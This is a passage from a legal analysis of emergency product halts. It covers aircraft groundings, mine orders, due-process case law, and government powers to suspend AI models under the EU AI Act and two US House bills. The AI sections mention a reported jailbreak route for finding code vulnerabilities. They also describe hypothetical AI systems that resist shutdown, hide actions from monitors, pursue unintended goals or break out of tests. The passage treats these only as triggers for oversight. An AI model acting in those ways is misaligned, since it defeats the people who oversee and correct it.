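| US aircraft halted | 74 | 109, then 167 with related models |
| What the FAA knew | The two flights had some similarities | An engine and pylon had come off |
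| What it found | A shared cause was possible | The fault was likely to exist or develop in others |
| What ended the grounding | Changes to the flight-control system, pilot training and maintenance | Inspection and replacement of a structural part |
| Length | 20 months | 6 months |
| Estimated cost | More than $18 billion, to Boeing | Up to $175 million, to FedEx |

The FAA made a stronger finding in 2025, after one crash, than it did in 2019, after two. The type of failure may explain this. An engine falling off shows that part of the aircraft broke, whereas a dive into the ground can have many causes. In January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s within hours of a panel blowing out of one over Portland, Oregon. Criticism of its delay in 2019 may also have made it quicker to act. Visible damage is a reasonable basis for acting quickly, but a regulator that waits for it will be slow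 to halt products with faulty software, which can affect a whole fleet without leaving a broken part.

### Imminent danger orders in mines

Section 107(a) of the Mine Act of 1977 gives a similar power to individual inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, an agency of the Department of Labor. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine the area it affects and order the operator to remove everyone from that area except the people needed to correct the danger. The order lasts until an inspector determines that the danger and its cause are gone.

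The Act defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends partly on how long the repair takes. Suppose a loose slab of roof has a 1 percent chance each hour of falling on a miner. The chance of an accident before a crew props it up is 1 percent if the work takes an hour and about 38 percent if it takes 48 hours.

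In *Freeman Coal Mining Co. v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1974), decided under an earlier law, the Seventh Circuit asked whether an accident was "at least just as probable as not" to happen before the repair. Neither slab would meet that test. When Congress wrote the 1977 Act, the responsible Senate committee refused to define imminent danger by a percentage and wanted inspectors to interpret their power broadly. The expected-cost rule supports the committee's position, because clearing part of a mine for a shift does far less harm than a death, which makes even odds much too high a threshold.

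A mine operator has 30 days to contest an order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of the Department of Labor. Neither the Commission nor a court may lift the order temporarily while the case continues, whereas a pesticide company can ask a judge for a stay.

Reviewing bodies give the inspector considerable latitude. In *Old Ben Coal Corp. v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1975), the Seventh Circuit upheld a withdrawal order, reasoning that an inspector is responsible for miners' lives and must decide quickly, so judges should support him unless he "abused his discretion or authority".

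The Commission held in *Utah Power & Light Co.* (1991) that an inspector abuses his discretion if he orders miners out of an area where no danger is imminent, even if he acts in good faith. For example, an unguarded conveyor in a locked tunnel that nobody will enter until next week could kill someone, but the operator has time to fit a guard, so the Commission should overturn an imminent danger order. The inspector can still cite the operator for the missing guard and set a deadline for installing one.

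In *Island Creek Coal Co.* (1993), the Commission added that a judge need not accept the inspector's perception of the danger. The government must show by a preponderance of the evidence that finding a danger was reasonable in the circumstances. This combines an ordinary standard of proof with a lenient test for harm. The government has to prove what the inspector saw and could have found out, but not that an accident would probably have happened.

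### What speed costs

An inspector can issue a mine order without a second opinion, so one who is tired or overcautious can stop production unchecked. The operator must then pay the idled miners for the rest of their shift, even if the Commission later overturns the order. The Act limits the damage by confining the order to the dangerous area, and an inspector can lift it as soon as the operator fixes the problem.

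Several officials can examine the evidence for grounding an aircraft, but the FAA may act without public comment, a cost estimate or a known cause. A mistaken grounding is much more expensive, because it stops well-maintained aircraft from flying along with dangerous ones. Neither the MAX order nor the MD-11 directive had an expiry date, unlike an emergency pesticide order. MD-11 owners waited six months for an approved repair, and neither the FAA nor Boeing had a deadline to produce one.

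## Defending the order and deciding when to lift it

The US Constitution lets officials halt a product before its owner has had a hearing, if the owner gets one soon enough afterwards. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth places the same limit on the states. Licences and stocks of goods count as property. The Supreme Court usually requires some hearing before the government takes property, but since at least 1908 it has upheld laws that let officials act first. A company that can't win on constitutional grounds can still challenge the agency's reasoning or show that the danger has passed.

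### Poultry and vitamins

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded that a cold-storage warehouse hand over 47 barrels of poultry to be destroyed. The inspectors said the meat was putrid. The warehouse company said it was wholesome and would keep for three months, leaving plenty of time for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city. The justices largely left legislatures to decide whether such cases need a prior hearing, and asked who would stop the company from moving the barrels in the meantime.

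The inspectors' opinion that the poultry was bad wasn't final. If they destroyed it, the owner could sue them, and they would have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat. The company objected that nobody could prove the meat was good once it was gone. But the inspectors would have the burden of persuasion, so losing the evidence should have hurt their case more than the owner's.

The inspectors had also shut the whole warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of goods, until the company surrendered the barrels. The Court remarked that this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", though the company had not pressed the point.

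In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the same reasoning to Nutrilite, a harmless food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley, vitamins and minerals. Federal officials seized shipments of it 11 times in late 1948 because they had probable cause to believe that its sales booklet misled buyers. An early version of the booklet claimed that Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped ailments ranging from ulcers to deafness. Each seizure began a court case in which the distributor could defend the booklet. The Court held that when only property is at stake, a hearing "at some stage" is enough.

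### How soon the hearing must come

A hearing "at some stage" could come years later, when it would be of little use. In Justice Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding what procedure someone is owed:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
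- what the government's interest is, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguards

The government had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits based on a questionnaire, a report from his doctor and another from a psychiatric consultant. He wanted a hearing before the benefits stopped. The Court ruled that he was not entitled to one, although a final decision could take more than a year. It reasoned that medical reports were fairly reliable, that Eldridge could respond in writing, and that he would receive the withheld benefits if he won.

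A simple example shows how the factors interact, though the Court used no formula. Suppose an agency issues 100 emergency orders, 20 of them mistaken. A hearing before each order would prevent 10 of the mistakes and save the companies involved $5 million each, or $50 million in total. It would also leave the 80 dangerous products on sale for another month, at a cost of $1 million each, or $80 million. Because the delay would cost more than the hearings would save, the agency should issue the orders first. If the hearings took only two weeks, the delay would cost $40 million, and the agency should hold them first.

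A company whose product is off the market has a stronger case than Eldridge did on the first factor, the private interest at stake, because it usually can't recover lost sales. The government's interest is also stronger, since waiting may injure people as well as cost money.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows when a hearing after a suspension comes too late. New York's racing board suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after a urine test found a drug in his horse. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could suspend him if it had probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that he had been at least negligent. The testing official's statement, "although untested and not beyond error", was enough to establish probable cause that the horse had been drugged, and the racing rules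 presumed negligence unless the trainer rebutted it.

But New York law set no deadline for Barchi's hearing, and it gave the board up to 30 days afterwards to decide. He could easily have served the full 15 days before the board had to prove anything. The state offered no reason for such a delay, so the Court ruled his suspension unconstitutional.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a much longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the FDIC and the bank. The law allowed 30 days to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide. The Court said judges should weigh the harm the delay causes, the government's reasons for it, and the chance that the interim decision was wrong. It thought a mistake unlikely because an independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable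 cause.

Most product suspensions lack that independent check, because the same agency gathers the evidence and issues the order. *Mallen* is therefore weaker support for making a manufacturer wait 90 days. An agency that expects to need months could strengthen its position by having outside experts review its finding at the start.

### Contesting an order, step by step

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), coal companies challenged a law that lets federal inspectors stop surface mining immediately if they find a danger to the public or a threat of serious environmental harm. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because it gave mine operators several ways to respond. An operator can:

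1. seek an informal review within the agency
2. ask the Secretary of the Interior for temporary relief, which the Secretary must grant or refuse within five days
3. take a refusal to court
4. have a formal hearing, followed by judicial review of the result

The trial judge had thought the inspectors' criteria too subjective. He pointed to three orders against one company that officials overturned on appeal, after the company had suffered significant losses. The Supreme Court took the reversals as evidence that the review process worked. That is only partly convincing, because the reversals came too late to prevent the losses. The trial judge had also wanted the agency to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours, but nobody had shown that it could do so or that five days was unreasonable.

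The request for temporary relief is often the most important step. In court, this is a request for a stay, which suspends the order while the case continues. Judges generally consider the same points as for a preliminary injunction, but here the company must show that it will probably win and that it will suffer harm that no later ruling can repair. A company whose accounts show that it will run out of money before the hearing has a stronger argument than one that says it is losing sales.

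Some laws forbid stays. Nobody may temporarily lift an imminent danger order under the Mine Act, and New York didn't allow stays for harness-racing trainers. Barchi argued that this was unequal treatment because thoroughbred trainers could get stays, but the Court rejected his claim. A legislature that forbids stays should set a short deadline for the hearing, since nothing else can limit the damage from a mistaken order.

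### What the judge re-examines

A judge who reviews the facts afresh hears the evidence and decides independently whether the product is dangerous. Under "arbitrary and capricious" review, the judge decides only whether the agency considered the evidence it had and reached a reasonable conclusion for the reasons it gave. An agency with a plausible case can therefore win even if the judge would have decided differently, as happened when Dow challenged the suspension of 2,4,5-T.

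Deferential review also has a disadvantage for agencies. Under the *Chenery* doctrine, described in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), courts judge an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave. Suppose an agency suspends a heater because of a laboratory test, but the laboratory tested the wrong model. Hospital records show that the suspended model is dangerous too, but the order doesn't mention them. If the judge were deciding the facts afresh, the agency's lawyers could introduce the records and win. On deferential review they generally can't, so the court sets the order aside and the agency has to issue a new one.

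Officials should therefore include every good reason they have at the time.

### The meaning of "imminent" after *Loper Bright*

From 1984 to 2024, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, which required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, though they may still consider the agency's view.

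Suppose a law lets an agency halt a product that poses an "imminent hazard", and the agency reads "imminent" as within five years. Before 2024, a judge who thought one year was the better reading had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Now she applies her own. The Administrative Procedure Act still requires her to defer to the agency's reasonable judgments about facts and policy, including its finding about how much harm will occur within that year.

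Congress can also leave the choice to the agency. The Court said that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" may give an agency flexibility, and it cited laws that depend on the EPA Administrator's judgment. EPA therefore probably has more freedom to decide which pesticide risks are "unreasonable" than which hazards are "imminent".

An agency's reading of a law is more persuasive if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. An agency that expects to use an emergency power should publish its definition of "imminent" well before an emergency, because a definition that first appears in an emergency order will look as if the agency wrote it to justify the order. EPA can also cite the D.C. Circuit's 1975 decision that an imminent hazard need not be a crisis. That decision came nine years before *Chevron*, so it doesn't depend on the *Chevron* doctrine,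 although courts outside that circuit don't have to follow it.

The end of *Chevron* deference may affect few cases. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that the doctrine mattered only when a court disagreed with an agency's reasonable reading of a statute. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer said appeals courts had mostly continued to uphold agencies' interpretations. The department defends those agencies, so its lawyer isn't neutral. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a mine-safety dispute over a truck maintenance facility in which the government did better after *Loper Bright* than before.

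Courts have not settled who decides whether undisputed facts meet the legal standard. If both sides agree that a heater will start burning people in 18 months, whether that danger is "imminent" could be a question of law for the judge or a judgment for the agency. A petition described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* asked the Supreme Court whether judges may defer to the agency when the facts are undisputed. In June 2026, the Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit because the government had conceded an error, which left the question open.

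### How orders fail

The dinoseb order is the clearest example of an emergency order failing in court because of poor reasoning. The other weaknesses below come from actions that survived, that no court has ruled on, or that the Supreme Court criticised in passing.

| Weakness | Example | What the official should write down |
|---|---|---|
| No explained link from facts to finding | EPA didn't explain why about three times its target dose of DCPA made serious harm likely | How the measured exposure leads to the harm the law names |
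| Benefits ignored | EPA never assessed the Northwest's berry crop before suspending dinoseb | Who will lose what during the halt |
| Milder measures not considered | Chicago shut a whole warehouse over 47 barrels | Why each obvious restriction would fall short |
| Stale evidence | FDA already had three of the four "new" Ixchiq reports when it approved the stricter label | What the agency has learned, and when |
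| Delay | The government sued over Lakkzoom heaters 43 months after the first fire reports | Why it is acting now and not earlier |

Delay is the hardest of these to judge. An agency that spends a year collecting evidence may issue a stronger order, but the company can then ask why there was no time for a hearing. The maker of DCPA could have asked this about the 15 months between EPA's risk assessment and its emergency order.

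When an agency was slow to issue an emergency order, the best argument for keeping the order in force is that the delay did not make the product any safer, and lifting the order would expose the public to harm because of the agency's mistake. This argument doesn't justify further delay. A judge who suspects that officials wasted months could refuse to stay the order and, where the law allows, require an early hearing.

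### Who must prove what before use resumes

A company can argue that the agency should never have issued an order, or it can accept that the order was right at first and argue that it should be lifted because the product is now safe. The nuclear regulator's staff must defend an order when a licensee challenges its immediate effect, but a party seeking to resume use often has to produce the new evidence of safety.

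| Order | What can end it |
|---|---|
| Emergency pesticide suspension | A final decision by EPA, or 90 days without cancellation proceedings |
| Clinical hold | FDA accepts the sponsor's answers to every deficiency |
| MD-11 grounding | The owner completes an approved inspection and repair |
| Mine withdrawal order | An inspector finds that the danger and its cause are gone |
| CPSC order to stop distribution | A judge finds that the product isn't imminently hazardous |
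| Suspension of an indicted bank officer | The officer shows that he poses no threat, or a jury acquits him |

Of these, only the pesticide order can lapse because the agency has failed to act. Under the others, doubt tends to keep the order in place. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Mallen*, noting that when the FDIC is unsure, it may give more weight to the public interest and keep the officer suspended.

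A badly drafted test can make it too easy to resume sales, even when the company bears the burden of proof. Suppose the harm from a dangerous product would be ten times the cost of halting its sale. The expected-cost rule then favours a halt whenever the probability of danger is above 10 percent. But the law lets the company resume sales if it shows, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the product is safe. If new tests reduce the probability of danger from 60 to 30 percent, the product is more likely safe than not, and sales resume at three times the threshold for a halt. The law should require the company to show that the probability of danger is below 10 percent.

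An expiry date forces the agency to renew the order or let it lapse. The date should allow enough time for the tests or hearing that could settle the matter, and the agency should have to make a new written finding for each renewal. If officials miss the deadline, a dangerous product could immediately return to the market, so a judge should be able to grant a short extension.

A suspension still needs a hearing even if it expires on a fixed date. Barchi's 15-day suspension was a problem partly because it could end before anyone had tested the evidence.

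An order without an expiry date can become permanent without a final decision. Suppose a company has $10 million in cash, sells only the suspended product and spends $2 million a month on rent and wages. It will run out of money in five months. If the full hearing is 18 months away, the company will have closed before it starts. Even a short halt can do lasting damage. In a separate opinion in *Barry v. Barchi*, Justice Brennan cited the trial court's finding that a temporary suspension can irreparably harm a harness-racing trainer's livelihood.

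The makers of DCPA and Ixchiq surrendered their US approvals before a full hearing, and UPS retired its MD-11s while the FAA's grounding was still in force. Companies also give up products for reasons other than safety, so none of these decisions proves that the product was too dangerous to use. A regulator that later cites them as precedents should say that the evidence was never fully tested.

### The case for protecting the company more

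Justice Jackson made the best case in his dissent in *Ewing*. The trial court had found that officials seized Nutrilite in widely separated parts of the country to harass the distributor and to injure its business through publicity before any trial. There was no emergency, since the product was at worst harmless and had been sold for years with the government's knowledge. The majority did not dispute these findings. Justice Frankfurter agreed with the majority about the law but joined Jackson's dissent, writing that he could not answer it.

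A company may also be unable to recover its losses. The poultry owner in 1908 could sue for the value of any wholesome meat that inspectors had destroyed. A pesticide maker gets no indemnity if EPA suspends its product and then decides it was safe enough to stay on the market.

In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), Massachusetts had suspended a driver's licence for 90 days because he refused a breath test. Four justices wanted more protection for the driver. Justice Stewart objected in dissent that the state had acted solely on a police officer's affidavit, without first letting the driver tell his side.

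The *Ewing* majority replied that a court able to stop the seizure of harmless vitamins could also stop the seizure of dangerous drugs, and the public would lose the quick protection Congress intended. This is a good reason not to require a full hearing before every halt, but it doesn't answer Jackson's narrower point that courts should be able to stop officials who use the power to ruin a business. A judge could hear that complaint promptly while the order stayed in force.

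Officials can also listen to the company before they act, even if they don't hold a hearing. Barchi learned of the test result 16 days before he lost his licence, and investigators gave him more than one chance to explain. When people are in immediate danger, officials may only have time for a telephone call, but they could still learn from it that the maker has already collected the bad batch.

Compensation for mistaken halts would restore some of the protection that the poultry owner had. It would be paid from a general fund so that officials don't become too cautious about ordering halts.

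## Halting an AI system under present law and pending bills

Governments have already halted several AI systems, mostly under laws written for other purposes, such as data protection, road safety and export control. In June 2026, the US government forced two of the most capable AI models off the market with a letter about the risk of foreign military spying. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Members of the US House have introduced two bills that would create an emergency power over AI, but neither appears to have become law by early December.

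### Chatbots and robotaxis

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy. EU privacy law lets such authorities restrict or ban data processing that breaks its rules. The Italian authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and noted that OpenAI didn't check users' ages. A bug had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an opt-out and an age check.

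In January 2025, the same authority blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It had asked the companies behind it what data they collected, and they replied that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this answer wholly inadequate. Missing information helped to justify the halt, as it does with the FDA's clinical holds.

Data protection law gives regulators a quick way to act against a chatbot, because almost every chatbot handles personal data. It is poorly suited to other dangers, since a chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent while handling its users' data lawfully.

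In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, using a law about the danger itself. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which Cruise disputed. One accident was fairly good evidence about the whole fleet because every car ran the same software. General Motors, Cruise's owner, abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

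In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. The harm was already happening in public, so officials did not have to predict it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Before restricting one group of users, an official should ask whether the company can tell them apart from other users,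 because if it can't, a partial restriction disrupts use as much as a full halt.

Commerce relied on an export rule that applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The harm test therefore concerned who might obtain the models. The export rule specifies no standard of proof, and six days later four House members wrote to ask Commerce which "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

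The public accounts of the evidence conflict. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Commerce's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. But Mayer Brown cites public reports that another US company had told officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

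The two accounts lead to opposite results under the expected-cost rule. If rival models could do the same things, halting these two prevented little harm, so L was small, while the burden H fell on what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. If the models had rare offensive abilities that anyone could unlock, L was far larger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the first account, and Commerce's letter lacked the facts outsiders needed to choose between the two.

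Commerce's legal authority was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. But a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that a bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access.

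Commerce's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay seems to read the existing rules correctly, but its comparison also suggests that they are a bad fit for AI.

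A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June, Commerce let certain organisations use Mythos 5 again, after the Secretary decided that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in Willison (2026). This may have left the court with nothing to decide.

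Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to halt models, but it wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

### The EU AI Act: suspicion, evaluation, restriction

The EU's AI Act separates AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, from the general-purpose models that many systems are built on. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Commission supervises the models.

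Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system. "Sufficient reason" is therefore the standard for opening an evaluation, and a ban normally comes only after the company has had a chance to act. Under Article 82, an authority can also require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

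For general-purpose models, the Act has a longer sequence:

- Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU.
- Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model, either to investigate such a risk or to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

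Article 93 of the Act sets no evidential standard for withdrawing a model, beyond requiring that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The phrase "serious and substantiated concern", which lawyers often describe as the standard for halting a model, applies only to requests to reduce a risk. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, since it would be odd if the Commission needed less to remove a model than to demand a better safeguard. "Substantiated" also fits the European courts' refusal to let authorities act on conjecture alone.

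The European Commission can gather strong evidence if it has time. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its access to a model may include the weights and everything the provider's employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider doesn't learn which tests the Commission is running.

### Interim measures on a first look

An evaluation may be too slow for an emergency. Article 5(3) of the same regulation, which took effect in August 2026, lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings to fine a provider. The Commission must identify an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make "a prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the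 Act.

An emergency power that depends on infringement protects careful companies, but a regulator may be unable to use it when someone gets around a careful company's safeguards. Suppose a company releases a very capable model without checking whether it can help people make nerve agents, and users soon discover that it can. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, so this looks like a clear breach. If the company had instead tested the model carefully and installed good safeguards, but a stranger found a way around them, the danger to the public might be the same. The Commission would then have to argue that the safeguards were inadequate from the start.

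The wording resembles that of a power the Commission has long had in competition cases. There, the damage must be irreparable as well as serious, and the order must last for a specified period. The AI regulation contains neither condition, so a provider facing an interim order should ask for an end date.

A provider might also argue that the Commission had no right to give itself this power. The regulation is based on two articles of the AI Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines, whereas Article 93 lets it "request" measures. The Commission could answer that ignoring such a request already exposes a provider to a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so an order only does the same thing faster. That answer is plausible but may not succeed, because an order binds the provider at once rather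 than punishing a refusal afterwards.

### The FRONTIER Act's harm test

Two of the House members who wrote to Commerce in June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced separate bills on 23 July. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a serious cyber incident involving its own models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

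Section 8 of Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or public release of a frontier model, but only after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

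A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
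- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill therefore sets a minimum for severity but none for probability. It also leaves the meaning of "imminent" unsettled, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Suppose a model could help an amateur create a dangerous virus, but the work would take three years. Read literally, the definition lets the Secretary act now because the risk is already present, even though any deaths are years away. A company would reply that "imminent" must require more than a present risk, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would choose between the two readings. The drafters could avoid the dispute by stating whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

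The emergency test in section 8 also omits benefits. Elsewhere, the bill requires the outside organisations that assess the largest developers to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the expected-cost rule. Section 8 has no such requirement, so a company could not use the argument that defeated the dinoseb order, which relied on the pesticide statute's duty to weigh benefits. The company could still argue that it was arbitrary to ignore a hospital's dependence on the model.

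### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full written finding, based on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow time for this, in which case the Secretary must explain that in writing.

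The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after the order began, whichever comes first. A developer that applies on the first day can expect a decision by day 30, and the order lapses by day 37 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A developer that applies on the tenth day may wait until day 40, when the order has only five days left. Developers therefore have good reason to apply at once, since a late request can let most of the order run before the Secretary must decide. John Barchi, the harness-racing trainer, won his case because his suspension could run out before the state had to prove anything.

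At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the term, so a court would probably look to the nuclear regulator's meaning, which requires less than a preponderance of the evidence. Unlike a reactor owner, the developer is entitled to all the information behind the order. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, also decides the case.

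A final order requires the written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time, by making a new finding on current facts. The bill provides no new hearing on a final order or a renewal. A reactor owner who contests a shutdown eventually gets a full hearing under the preponderance standard, but under this bill a model could stay suspended for years without the government ever having to meet that standard.

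The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making the written finding, but only if Commerce has published relevant methods. A Secretary who published no methods would therefore never have to prepare an assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring Commerce to publish its methods within a year.

The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except to hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine the evidence. But the bill also bars a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The federal district court in Washington reviews final orders and can overturn one only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

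The Secretary may receive some independent evidence before any of this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers must hire a licensed outside assessor, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. In *Mallen*, the Supreme Court allowed a long wait for a hearing partly because a grand jury had already examined the case. An assessor's referral could serve the same purpose, although the Secretary may act without one.

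### Copies and other routes to a halt

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The FAA similarly infers danger from one aircraft to others of the same design, but an AI order can reach much further. A small model trained only to translate, using the suspended model's answers, might be harmless, and the order would still cover it. The Secretary should therefore state in each order why the danger would extend to these other models.

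Under the bill, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte and his colleagues had asked Commerce in June what criteria it would use to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, and the bill requires every order to state the conditions for lifting it. But the bill's restriction on using other powers would apply only when the official acts because of such a risk. Commerce based its June letter on possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary might avoid section 8 by giving the same reason.

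### What triggers the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

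The bill's publicity makes the power sound preventive. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the power applies to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's own text, however, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident has occurred". A risk is not enough, however serious. Yet nobody needs to have been hurt, because only the last of these four kinds of incident requires harm:

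- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage

The confusion may come from a separate provision on "credible risk". Under that provision, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to build graduated controls, such as slowing a system down, for use when an incident seems likely. The provision concerns what a company must be able to do and doesn't widen the Secretary's power to issue orders.

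The two bills therefore cover different situations.

| Situation | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help make a deadly virus, but nobody has tried | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable, material and imminent | No |
| A public model hides what it is doing from a monitor during harmless office work | Only if this points to a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| A shopping assistant pursues a goal its operator did not intend | Almost certainly not | Arguably, though the order must be proportionate |
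| A model that only its developer's staff can use resists shutdown | Yes, if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Probably not, because the bill covers technology offered to outsiders |

A trigger based on events is easier to prove than one based on forecasts, since the Secretary can point to logs of what the system did. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so the government cannot act on test results alone. That exclusion is sensible when a tester deliberately provokes bad behaviour in a closed environment. But if a model breaks out of the test and enters an outside company's servers, its developer could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. The drafters should end the exclusion when the model leaves the controlled environment.

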